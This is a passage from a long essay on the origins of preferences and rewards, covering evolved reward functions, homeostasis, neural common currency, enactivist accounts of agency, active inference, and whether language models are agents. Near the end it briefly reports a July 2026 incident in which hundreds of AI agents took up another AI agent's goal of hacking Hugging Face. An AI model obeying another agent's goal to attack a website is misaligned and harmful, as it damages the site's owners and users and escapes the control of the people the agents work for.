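The animals in these models choose once, but real animals learn over a lifetime. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) ask which rewards would best help animals learn. They distinguish a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life without the agent seeing the score, from a reward function, which produces the signals the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is the one whose learners have the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

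Their simulated agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions vary between environments. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking relieves its thirst, but at each later step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again. Fitness goes up by 1 for each step on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat.

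Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The agents lived for 75,000 steps and learned by a standard method. The best reward function was:

| State | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The reward function penalises thirst, although thirst doesn't appear in the fitness function. The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most, and the thirst penalty in that row is 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone had some penalty of this kind. Too large a penalty was also harmful, because the agent focused so much on avoiding thirst that it neglected to eat.

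With unlimited time, the agent could have learned to drink even if it were rewarded only for eating, since its learning method eventually finds the best policy. But an agent with a limited life does better if it dislikes thirst from the start. It can learn where the water is, so it doesn't need to inherit that knowledge. As in Rayo and Robson's model, the inherited reward reflects what all the environments have in common, and the agent learns what is particular to its own.

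The experiment shows that a reward can increase fitness without resembling it, but it doesn't show that evolution would find such a reward, because Singh and colleagues used a computer to check all 3,240 candidates. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), a later simulation, is closer to biology. Each agent inherits its parent's reward function with random changes, learns from it, and dies of hunger or old age, so no central program selects which reward functions survive.

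### Does selection lead to a single scale?

A utility function puts everything an agent cares about on one scale, so a gain in food can make up for a loss of safety. Natural selection might instead have produced separate likes and fears with no common measure.

In *The Descent of Preferences*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2018) argues that selection does tend to favour a common scale. He uses "preference" for a state inside an animal that represents how valuable an action is in the animal's current situation. The animal needn't be conscious of this state. This is a version of the mentalist reading, but it applies to rats and insects as much as to people.

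He starts from the fact that an animal has one body with many possible uses. It can't run in two directions at once, and if it goes to drink, it gives up whatever it could have eaten in the meantime. Each action has drawbacks and benefits of several kinds, involving energy, water, time, danger and chances to mate. A thirsty animal may have to choose between a safe place to drink and a dangerous place that has food and potential mates. If it represents the overall value of each action, it can compare them and pick the better one more often.

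Spurrett argues that the scale has to be abstract because no concrete quantity would always work. Calories are a good measure of success for a starving animal but not for one dying of thirst. People who aren't poor are more likely to run short of time than of money when they buy groceries.

There are simpler ways to control a body. Sea slugs will eat almost anything, including eggs, but while they lay their own they release a hormone that suppresses eating. The slug doesn't have to represent its eggs as a bad meal. Such overrides could control all of an animal's behavior, with escape always taking priority over drinking and drinking over eating. Spurrett replies that an animal with a fixed order of priorities misses good trade-offs. If any amount of safety outranks any amount of food, the animal will starve to avoid a negligible risk. But very hungry animals often forage in risky places that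 well-fed ones avoid.

He therefore expects preferences to evolve where an animal can use the same muscles for many purposes, where its needs and opportunities are hard to discern, and where the benefits outweigh the burden of the extra machinery. Because of the last condition, he thinks no organism represents expected utility completely and consistently. He describes three kinds of compromise.

Nerves have limited capacity, so they signal how far something differs from a recent average rather than its absolute size. Cells in the eye respond to light this way, and there is some evidence that the brain's signals of value do too. An animal with such signals may value the same food differently depending on what else is available. Brains also save effort by grouping options. An animal might switch from feeding to fleeing whenever danger passes some threshold, without comparing particular meals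 with particular escape routes. Finally, the brain probably has no central register of values. Spurrett thinks that different parts of the brain evaluate things separately and don't always communicate, so their evaluations can conflict.

Samuelson and Swinkels show that some apparent inconsistencies may be useful in themselves. In their model, an animal does better if its utility depends on whether food is in front of it. They suppose that our ancestors could judge quite well whether a particular hunt was too dangerous, but were bad at judging whether they could safely skip a meal, since even a long run of good years can end in famine. The best utility function for such an animal gives its own judgement more weight in deciding whether to hunt than in deciding whether to eat food it already has. A moderate pleasure in eating, together with a dislike of seeing food go uneaten, has this effect.

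One example is the bowl of cashews that people put away before dinner. Suppose eating the nuts has a utility of 0.1, leaving them uneaten in plain view has a utility of −0.2, and a guest believes that eating them will lower her utility by 0.2 later. With no nuts in sight, her utility is 0. With the bowl in front of her, it is −0.1 if she eats them (0.1 − 0.2) and −0.2 if she doesn't. So she eats them, but she would have preferred the bowl to stay in the pantry.

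No utility function over eating and not eating can represent this guest, because the value of not eating depends on where the bowl is. A utility function can represent the guest if we include the bowl's location in the description of each outcome. This redescription is informative because the model determines in advance which detail should matter and why. It predicts the effect for food people can see or smell, but not for food in the freezer.

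### Vicarious selectors

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied knowledge as a product of evolution, thought of an animal's likes and dislikes as substitutes for natural selection. An animal that eats a poisonous berry may die, and such deaths are one way selection removes harmful eating habits. An animal that finds the berry bitter spits it out before being poisoned. Campbell called a mechanism like taste, which can stop a harmful action before it kills the animal, a vicarious selector.

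Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses Campbell's idea to explain how values arose. He finds a primitive case in bacteria. When a swimming bacterium senses that food is becoming scarcer or poison more concentrated, it changes direction, and keeps doing so until things improve. Biologists call this chemotaxis. The bacterium needs to detect only that its situation is getting worse, and doesn't have to know where the food is.

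More complex animals have selectors that act earlier. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn, but an animal that can see a thorn bush and anticipate the pain doesn't need to touch it. Campbell described this arrangement as a nested hierarchy, in which later selectors stand in for more primitive ones and work over longer periods. All selectors are fallible, since some poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but natural selection removes animals whose selectors fail systematically.

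Heylighen claims that this system never combines its evaluations into a single utility. Selectors act locally, on different aspects of a problem and over different lengths of time. He describes conflicts between them as a kind of discussion in the brain among the mechanisms that produce values.

I think this is plausible as a claim about mechanism, but separate sensors are a problem only for the mentalist reading, not for the as-if reading. Suppose a bacterium is swimming towards both food and poison. It can only carry on or turn, so something has to convert two readings into one action. If enough extra food makes it carry on despite the poison, its behaviour contains a rate of exchange between the two, and a theorist can describe that behaviour with a single number. If any trace of poison makes it turn, there is no such rate. We need experiments to find out which of these happens, because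 knowing that the sensors are separate doesn't tell us.

Heylighen also describes a person's goal as an outcome that "scores high on their value system". It is hard to see how an outcome could score high overall if nothing combines the separate evaluations. He could reply that the discussion in the brain produces a decision without computing a total. A committee whose members have vetoes can also decide without adding anything up, and as the pizza example showed, such a committee may have no single utility function.

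### Reward as the restoring of balance

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as its temperature and water content near a suitable level, or set point. The psychologist Clark Hull held that departures from balance create drives, such as hunger and thirst, and that whatever reduces a drive is rewarding. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin connected this idea to reinforcement learning by defining reward as how much closer the body's state moves to its set point.

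Suppose the set point for water is 10, a drink adds 2, and we measure distance as the square of the gap.

| Water level before the drink | Squared distance before | Squared distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same drink is very rewarding to a very thirsty animal, slightly rewarding to a slightly thirsty one, and unpleasant to one that has had enough. A theory that gave water a fixed value couldn't explain this. The model also explains why an animal doesn't make itself thirsty for the pleasure of drinking. If its water level falls from 10 to 4, it loses 36 units of reward. Three drinks then bring 20, 12 and 4 units, which only makes up the loss, and if the animal discounts later rewards, it ends up worse off.

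The reward is still a single number, even though a body has many set points. For example, the animal might have a second set point of 10 for food, with each meal adding 2 and the two squared distances added together. If its water level is 4 and its food level is 7, a drink brings a reward of 20 and a meal brings 8, so it drinks. A second drink would bring 12, so it drinks again. Its water level is now 8, and a third drink would bring only 4, so it eats. One unchanging function of its bodily state explains both its earlier preference for drinks and its later preference for meals.

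Hamidi and Deacon (2026) are critics of the single scale, but in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* they agree that having several drives doesn't rule out a single reward, because a fixed formula can combine them. They object that some drives work as limits to stay within rather than quantities to trade off against each other, which bears on whether every goal can take the form of a reward.

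By adding the squares, we assumed that being 3 units short of food is exactly as bad as being 3 units short of water. If we gave water twice the weight, a third drink and the meal would each be worth 8, so the animal would have no reason to prefer drinking first. The idea of balance doesn't determine these weights, so we have to infer them from the animal's choices or explain them by selection.

Balance also can't explain all motivation. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review findings that psychologists cited against Hull. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Animals that aren't hungry still prefer some foods to others.

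Hull's followers could answer that animals learn to enjoy exploring because it has led to food. But children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this. A signal that is rewarding only because it predicts food also stops being rewarding if food no longer follows it, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding without food. Singh and colleagues conclude that animals are born finding exploration rewarding because it helped their ancestors leave descendants. On their account, curiosity and hunger have the same kind of origin and differ only in how directly each is connected to reproductive success.

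### Is there a common currency in the brain?

If animals compare different goods on one scale, researchers might find that scale in the brain. They would look for activity that rises with an option's value, whatever the option is. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between two sips of juice and a look at another monkey's face. On the simplest version of the hypothesis, some group of cells should respond equally to both.

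The evidence in favour that Spurrett reviews includes a 1996 experiment by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover. They gave rats a choice between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, which rats find rewarding. In some trials, one option combined the two. The rats' choices took account of what they would be giving up, including when it was the combination. Shizgal and Conover inferred that the brain must represent the value of all competing rewards on a single dimension. Spurrett doesn't go that far, and "must" is too strong, because the experiment shows that rats can trade one good against another but is only indirect evidence of how their brains produce those choices.

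Recordings from single brain cells are more direct. In 1999, Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher trained monkeys to choose between two targets by looking at one, and rewarded them with juice. They recorded from cells that become active before the eyes move towards a particular place. Before each eye movement, activity in the cells for each target varied with how much juice the monkey could expect from looking there. Michael Dorris and Glimcher found a similar relationship in 2004 in monkeys playing a strategic game for water.

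Each of those experiments used only one kind of drink as a reward, so neither could show how the brain compares different kinds of reward. In 2008, Jeffrey Klein, Robert Deaner and Platt found that activity in cells that control eye movements reflected the value of both social rewards and drinks. This is better evidence for a common currency, at least for choices that a monkey makes with its eyes.

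For evidence about people, Spurrett relies on a 2012 survey by Dino Levy and Glimcher. In the studies it covers, activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, rose with monetary gains, the expected value of uncertain payments and the discounted value of delayed ones. Other studies used consumer goods, food and drink, pain or a person's reputation alongside or instead of money, and found consistent correlations. But a region can respond to both money and juice without measuring them on the same scale. To show that the scale is shared, researchers need to find that options a person values equally produce equal activity.

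Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence on the other side, much of it about dopamine, a chemical that brain cells release when a reward is better than expected. In the simplest theory, all dopamine cells signal the same number, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted. A 2024 study by Lee and colleagues found instead that individual dopamine cells respond to errors about different features of a situation. In 2025, Weber and colleagues reported that several independent pathways carry rewarding signals about the state of the body to the dopamine system.

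Neither finding rules out a common currency, because separate pathways may feed into a later comparison. But the findings do count against the idea that a single reward signal reaches every part of the brain unchanged. Hamidi and Deacon also mention simulations by Dulberg and colleagues, in which agents made up of several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents that maximised one combined reward. The simulations show that keeping objectives separate can be an advantage, which is a reason selection might favour it, but they are not evidence about any actual brain.

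Spurrett's patchwork fits these results better than either extreme. Animals seem to compare different rewards on roughly a common scale when they choose between two targets or two levers in an experiment. We have much less reason to think they use the same scale for everything they do. A utility function may therefore describe how a rat chooses between sugar and stimulation, but not describe well how the same rat decides when to stop feeding and run.

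### Why a preference spread and what the agent wants

Natural selection explains why a preference became common, but the reason it spread may be quite different from what someone with that preference wants. A taste for sweetness spread because sweet foods supplied energy. But a person who puts artificial sweetener in her coffee wants a sweet drink with few calories, and she gets one. If her real aim were energy or descendants, her choice would be a mistake.

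When Heylighen describes organisms as having a value system aimed at maximising their fitness, he tends to conflate what they want with what evolution selects for. The models at the start of this section suggest instead that animals evolved to want food and sex because they could not aim at fitness. Fitness explains why animals want these things, but it is not something they want. Similarly, the simulated agent in the hunger and thirst experiment never received its fitness score.

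Selection doesn't explain every preference. As Hamidi and Deacon note, evolution also includes chance changes that spread without being useful. Someone who loves the Mongolian folk music of her childhood didn't inherit that love, though she may have inherited a capacity to become attached to what she grew up with.

It is also hard to infer from an evolutionary explanation which preferences are an agent's own. Samuelson and Swinkels describe a diner who orders the steak and feels he would have been happier if he had never entered the restaurant. Suppose he had resolved to eat less meat. Selection may have given him both the craving for steak and the foresight that led to the resolution. He might regard the craving as something that happens to him and the resolution as what he really wants, or he might decide that the resolution was only vanity. Knowing how the craving and the foresight evolved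 doesn't settle which desire he should identify with.

The programmers of these simulations can point to the line of code that contains the reward. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in us. It might be a feeling of pleasure, a desire, or a signal that changes our habits without our noticing. If it is such a signal, a theory of where rewards come from doesn't yet explain where our desires come from.

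Hamidi and Deacon argue that three explanations of preferences each assume something that itself needs explaining. Reinforcement learning takes rewards as given, theories of homeostasis derive rewards from set points, and natural selection is supposed to explain the set points. But selection requires organisms that already keep themselves alive and reproduce, so Hamidi and Deacon look for the origin of goals in that activity.

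## Can an agent's goals come from keeping itself alive?

A bacterium has to keep working in order to exist. It takes in sugar, uses it to build proteins and a membrane, and replaces these parts as they wear out. Enactivists think goals begin with this kind of activity. They are philosophers and cognitive scientists who explain minds by what living bodies do in their surroundings, instead of by computation in the head. Their argument has four steps:

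1. A living system continually produces the parts of which it consists. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this process autopoiesis in the early 1970s.
2. Such a system is precarious, meaning that it stops existing unless its own activity keeps it going.
3. Some of its exchanges with its surroundings therefore help it to continue, and others threaten it. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. This difference gives the bacterium a norm, a standard by which its actions succeed or fail for the bacterium itself.
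4. If the system regulates its exchanges by this norm, it is an agent.

If the argument works, it provides a basis for the preferences that representation theorems take as given. Sugar can be better than poison for a bacterium even if the bacterium has no preference ranking.

The fourth step requires more than the first. According to Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024), the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo points out that a system could produce itself without being able to compensate for trouble. We can imagine a cell that rebuilds itself while food is plentiful but does nothing when food runs short. Di Paolo calls the missing ability adaptivity, and thinks it comes in degrees, whereas a system either is autopoietic or isn't. A candle flame also lacks adaptivity. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, so it keeps itself going for a while, but it can't look for more wax.

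### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this argument into a test in *Defining Agency* (2009). They started from the ordinary idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment, and derived three conditions from this idea.

The first is individuality, which means that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because its processes depend on one another and produce the membrane around them. Formally, a process belongs to the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other. Sunlight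 keeps a plant alive but doesn't depend on the plant, so it belongs to the environment.

Abel and colleagues argued that an agent's boundary depends on the observer's frame of reference. Defining the boundary by which parts depend on one another partly answers them, because the observer can't then put it just anywhere. But a person and the bacteria in her gut also depend on one another, so someone still has to judge how much dependence makes things part of the same agent.

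The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the agent to be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining the source as whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and is still acting. They also considered measuring which side has more statistical influence on the other. That fails for a diver, whose fall looks much like the fall of someone who slipped off the same cliff. They settled on the idea that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. In slightly simplified form, their equations are

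dS/dt = F(S, E; p), dE/dt = G(S, E; p), Δp = H(S).

S is the agent's state, E is the environment's state, and p stands for the conditions. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. The third applies only at certain times, and in it only the agent changes p. The diver changes p when she jumps, because she goes from solid ground to free fall.

The third condition is normativity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor doesn't aim at anything, so it can't succeed or fail. Barandiaran and colleagues apply all three conditions to five cases:

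| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent in the interaction described. The kitten benefits from warmth that its mother provides. A protocell, a small chemical network inside a membrane, is a simpler case than the bacterium. If it pumps ions out to keep its internal concentrations within the limits it can survive, it regulates its own exchanges and meets all three conditions.

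### Habits that sustain themselves

The definition allows for networks that aren't made of chemical reactions. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that patterns of brain activity or social habits could also form a network of processes that keep one another going. A habit is precarious because it fades if nobody practises it.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use this idea to explain human goals. They describe a person as a mesh of habits that asserts its own identity through the person's actions. Their example is a philosopher struggling to write a good paper. Her metabolism doesn't depend on the paper, but she thinks of herself as a philosopher, and writing badly threatens that identity.

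Researchers have tested the extension on a simulated robot. Its sensors and motors are coupled to a medium that changes as the robot moves, so the more the robot repeats a way of moving, the more likely that way of moving becomes. Some patterns of movement maintain themselves this way. Analysis suggested that some of these self-maintaining patterns qualify as individuals under the definition and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist.

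The simulation shows that something other than a metabolism could meet the conditions, and researchers can inspect every process in it. It is weaker evidence about people, because the programmer wrote the rule by which repetition strengthens a movement, and psychologists would have to determine whether human habits form networks of the right kind.

### Where the regress stops

Hamidi and Deacon reach a similar view by asking where the chain of explanation for an agent's goals ends. Rewards are traced to set points, and set points to natural selection, but natural selection needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. They say that a robot's norms are borrowed because an engineer gives it its reward function. Adding a bonus for curiosity doesn't help, because an engineer designed the bonus too. An animal can't borrow its norms from evolution in the same way, because evolution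 has no aims of its own.

One could end the regress by supposing that it began with a molecule, such as RNA, that happened to copy itself. Hamidi and Deacon object that this makes the origin of life a lucky accident, and that a molecule carries information only if some system can read it. They look instead for a physical process that would produce such a system.

The difficulty is that most self-organising processes hasten their own end. Heat flowing through a pan of water can organise the water into rolling currents, but the currents carry heat away faster and so use up the temperature difference that drives them. Hamidi and Deacon propose a way for two such processes to restrain each other, which Deacon calls autogenesis. In the first process, molecules speed up one another's production. In the second, molecules stick together to form a container. If the first process also produces the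 material for the container, a container tends to form around the molecules from the first process and stops them from drifting apart. If the container breaks, production starts again and another container forms.

The relation between the two processes, rather than any particular molecule, lasts through these repairs. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this relation could pass to new copies and, over many generations, come to be stored in molecules such as DNA. The unit has a boundary and can succeed or fail at persisting, so they count it as a minimal agent that meets the three conditions. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how anything similar happens in a brain, and that a minimal agent isn't enough for a theory of human agency.

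Whether the regress is a problem depends on what we want to explain. To explain why people like sweet food, we can cite the energy in ripe fruit and stop there. The origin of life matters if we want to know why anything is good or bad for a living thing at all. Even then, autogenesis only gives natural selection something to work on. We still need selection to explain why the human body keeps itself near 37°C.

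### Solving problems without maximising

Enactivists have also proposed a replacement for utility maximisation as an account of how people choose. *Enactive Problem Solving and Chatbot Architectures* (Viale and Gallagher, 2026) follows the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in calling the history of expected utility theory a "repair program". Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, and psychologists later made other adjustments to fit choices like those Allais described, but each repair kept the weighted average.

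Viale and Gallagher's main complaint is that expected utility theory describes only the last step of a decision. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that people first have to frame the problem, set goals and find alternatives before comparing them. On the standard account, a student choosing a university already has a list of courses, estimates how each will turn out, and picks the one with the highest expected utility. Savage himself limited his theory to "small worlds", in which the chooser knows every relevant state and consequence in advance.

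Viale and Gallagher replace the calculation with a cycle of action and feedback. The student might visit a campus, sit in on a lecture, and hear from someone there about a course she didn't know existed. What she discovers depends on what psychologists call affordances, the actions her surroundings allow someone like her to take. A mechanic with a flat tyre has different options from someone who has never held a wrench. Mood and social rules about what one ought not to do also matter. She keeps her autonomy as long as she can improvise a response when something constrains her, even if she relies heavily on other people to do so.

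This is a better description of how people come to have options. It works less well as a replacement for preferences, because feedback has to be good or bad by some standard. If the student enjoys the lecture and crosses off a campus that feels bleak, she already cares about what a lecture is like and how a place feels. Viale and Gallagher's criticism also applies only to expected utility theory as psychology, not to the reading on which people merely choose as if they were maximizing utility. They themselves say that von Neumann and Morgenstern never meant to describe how people choose.

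### Goals that work against survival

If norms come from staying alive, it is odd that people choose celibacy or death.

Celibacy is the easier case, because a celibate monk keeps himself alive as well as anybody else and the three conditions don't mention reproduction. It is a puzzle for anyone who thinks people aim at leaving descendants. It is also harder for Hamidi and Deacon to explain, because they describe an organism's ultimate goal as surviving long enough to replicate. They could reply that replication explains how agents came to exist but isn't what each agent wants.

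Habits help to explain some choices that endanger life. A hunger striker may have built her life around a cause, so that eating would violate the norm of her identity as a campaigner, even though refusing food violates the norm of her metabolism. Her refusal can still count as adaptive under the formal definition, which only requires an action to help maintain some of the processes that make up the agent.

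But this doesn't explain how someone can want to die because nothing matters to her any more. She isn't protecting an identity. An enactivist could say that her self-maintenance has broken down, and in many cases of illness that may be right. It seems wrong about someone near the end of a terminal disease who calmly declines further treatment, because she doesn't seem to be failing by her own standards.

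Allowing habits to generate norms also produces too many norms. Smoking sustains itself, since each cigarette makes the next more likely, so a smoker who quits has failed by the habit's own norm. Barandiaran and Almendros would consider her whole network of habits, which may include looking after her health. But if smoking conflicts with that habit, their account doesn't determine which of the two reflects what she really wants. The account based on natural selection has the same problem with the diner who ordered the steak.

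### From "does continue" to "should continue"

Barandiaran and colleagues claim that precariousness gives an organism something it ought to do, whether or not it does it. A bacterium can fail to find food, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) generalizes the point, arguing that explanations of agents use norms in place of laws and goals in place of equilibria.

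Biology seems to establish only the conditional claim that a bacterium must find sugar if it is to continue existing. A candle flame likewise needs oxygen to continue, but nobody concludes that it ought to have oxygen. An enactivist will answer that the flame doesn't regulate anything, and that a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room but doesn't depend on that temperature to exist. A bacterium regulates its exchanges with its environment, and its existence depends on the result.

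This difference lets a biologist say that a bacterium has made a mistake without asking what anyone designed it for, which she can't do with a thermostat. But the "ought" that Barandiaran and colleagues derive is a standard of success for an organism, and it doesn't determine what a rational agent should prefer. A tumour cell also maintains itself and regulates its exchanges with the body around it, so by the same reasoning it succeeds when it thrives. And a person who learns that some action would prolong her life can still ask whether she should take it.

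### Which preferences does it explain?

For simple organisms, the enactive account explains some specific preferences. A bacterium's metabolism determines which chemicals it can use and which damage it, so we can work out from its chemistry what is good for it, but this doesn't settle what it pursues. In the table above, Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose metabolism influences how it swims. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals they can't use, and to explain this we need to know what was useful to their ancestors.

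Most human preferences make little difference to survival. Someone who prefers coffee to tea will stay alive drinking either. Her habits may explain why she reaches for the coffee, but not why she finds tea exactly as good as a 70% chance of coffee. The norm of keeping herself alive doesn't explain this either, because it only separates what sustains her from what threatens her, and both drinks sustain her.

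Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to come in degrees. One natural measure of degree is the agent's chance of continuing, which would rank all its options. An agent that always chose the option with the best chance of keeping it alive until some fixed date would be an expected utility maximiser, with a utility of 1 for being alive on that date and 0 for being dead. The enactive account is therefore compatible with a utility function, but few people have this one, since they accept small risks of death for small gains, such as when they cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

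### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, also starts from organisms that keep themselves within certain limits. It replaces the utility function with a probability distribution over what the agent will observe. In Levine's example, a creature expects a body temperature of 37°C and finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. An agent's surprise at an observation is defined as −log p, where p is the probability the agent assigned to that observation.

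The agent has a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. It prefers the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

expected free energy = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ).

Here xₜ is the observation at step t and zₜ is the state of the world, which the agent can't see directly. The first sum is the agent's expected surprise, measured against its goals. The second is the information it expects to gain about the state of the world from its observations.

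The first sum, taken alone, is just preferences under another name. In Levine's translation, if the utility of a sequence of events is Σ log g(xₜ), then minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. The translation also works in reverse, because any bounded utility function over observations equals log g plus a constant.

*A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) shows why the formula uses a logarithm. Ortega and Braun require that more probable events have higher rewards, and that rewards add up, so that the reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given coffee. The corresponding probabilities multiply, and only the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. They also prove that we can convert a list of utilities into probabilities. If coffee has a utility of 1, tea 0.7 and water 0,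 one conversion gives coffee a probability of about 47%, tea 35% and water 17%.

Ortega and Braun motivate this by suggesting that a system finds its more probable histories more desirable. On that view, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten prefers heads, and one of their examples treats such a coin as a non-adaptive agent. This view has the same weakness as the utility function that rewarded a robot for twitching, because it fits the coin's behaviour without showing that anything is good or bad for the coin.

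The information term is a genuine addition. Suppose a machine holds either coffee or water, with equal probability, and the agent will find out which by taking a drink. Using the probabilities above and natural logarithms, the scores are as follows, with lower scores better:

| Option | Expected surprise | Expected information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee for certain | 0.746 | 0 | 0.746 |
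| Tea for certain | 1.046 | 0 | 1.046 |
| The machine | 1.246 | 0.693 | 0.553 |

Expected surprise ranks the options in the same order as the original drinks example. Once we subtract the information the agent would gain, it prefers the machine to a guaranteed coffee, even though coffee is the best drink the machine could contain. No utility function over drinks can represent this preference, because a gamble's expected utility can't be higher than the utility of its best prize. We could restore a utility function by including what the agent learns in the description of each outcome, but this would make the outcomes more complicated.

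The scale of the utilities now matters too, because in active inference it determines how much the agent will give up to satisfy its curiosity. If we multiply all the utilities by 10 before converting them, the agent takes the certain coffee, with a score of about 0.05 against 4.36 for the machine. The same multiplication would change nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

Active inference is also narrower than expected utility theory in one respect. Because g covers only observations, the agent can't distinguish a good result from a convincing illusion of one. Nor can g represent a woman's wish for her children to thrive after her death, since she will never observe whether they do.

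None of this explains where the goals come from. Critics of active inference have long objected that an agent that only avoided surprise would sit in a dark, quiet room, where it could predict everything. Levine reports the standard answer that the goal distribution and the information term give the agent reasons to leave. But the goal distribution helps only if it favours something other than darkness. Someone has to specify that preference or explain it by evolution, as with the set points in theories of homeostasis.

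Enactivists disagree about whether active inference is compatible with their view. Barandiaran and Almendros find it relatively consistent with their account of a self-maintaining network, but they note that Di Paolo and several others have raised severe objections to equating the two theories. One reason for doubt is that an agent could minimise expected free energy just as well if g favoured a fatal temperature. On the enactive account, a fatal temperature is bad for an organism whatever the organism expects.

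### Are language models agents?

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT, and conclude that they are not autonomous agents.

They find no individuality, because people build and maintain the model, and its own activity does nothing to keep it in existence. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the network of calculations, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever the calculations are about.

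Barandiaran and Almendros find no normativity either, because a model isn't precarious and its training goals come from outside it. They add that a model can often identify its mistakes when a user asks, but not otherwise. This is their weakest evidence, since they also describe newer "reasoning" models that review their own steps. Their main point doesn't depend on it, because nothing happens to a model that leaves an error in a proof, even though correcting the error would meet a standard.

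Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed verdict on whether language models have interactional asymmetry. A model responds to a prompt and then stops. But its own output becomes part of its input as it generates text, and when engineers give it a memory, tools and instructions to plan, it can shape much of what it later responds to. They call language models "interlocutor automata" and compare ChatGPT to a library that talks.

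Barandiaran and Almendros accept that other theories of mind lead to other answers. Some philosophers define mental states by what they do, so that believing it will rain is whatever state leads someone who hears a forecast to take an umbrella. Language models can make such inferences, and on this view Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to deny them agency. For the philosopher Luciano Floridi, agency requires only that a system can act without outside control, and he describes systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros object that this definition ignores the difference between reaching for a bicycle and being blown towards it by the wind.

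Levine takes a more practical view. He thinks it is increasingly useful to predict AI agents by attributing goals to them, as Dennett recommended. He cites an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. The incident is evidence against the idea that such systems only carry out a person's instructions. It doesn't refute Barandiaran and Almendros, who would say that the agents had borrowed their goal from a program instead of a person. People also borrow many of their goals from one another, but on the enactive account they differ from such systems because they have something of their own at stake in the goals they take up. A system could still break into a website without having anything at stake.

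Tomczyk argues that a system can meet the three conditions without being alive as a whole. A person and a device that helps them think can together form one agent, and a group of people can also form one, because the living parts supply the self-maintenance. A language model could therefore be part of an agent without being one itself. She also suggests that if engineers ever build an autonomous system from scratch, it will function just like an organism without being biologically alive.

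Engineers could try to do this by giving a machine something to maintain. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) proposes AI systems that monitor internal variables such as energy, heat and uncertainty, and try to keep each within a suitable range. The system's reward is its task score minus a penalty for leaving those ranges. Candia-Rivera hopes this will prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal problems, but subtraction alone doesn't ensure that. If a task is worth 60 points and the penalty for the damage it causes is 50, the system still gains 10 points by doing the task.

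Candia-Rivera doesn't claim that such a machine would have any real concern for itself. If a designer chooses the ranges and the machine would run just as well outside them, its norms still come from the designer. A robot that had to find its own electricity and repair its own parts would be more like the bacterium, because it would stop working if it failed to do so.

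## Can every goal be written as a reward to be maximised?

A designer who didn't want Candia-Rivera's machine to accept damage in return for points could raise the penalty to 100 or 1,000 and hope that some number expresses what she wants. According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, all of our goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization" of the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. If so, some reward function will express what the designer wants.

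John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Combined with this description, the reward hypothesis implies that a program able to maximise any reward could pursue any goal, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). If the hypothesis is true, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

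### Is reward enough for intelligence?

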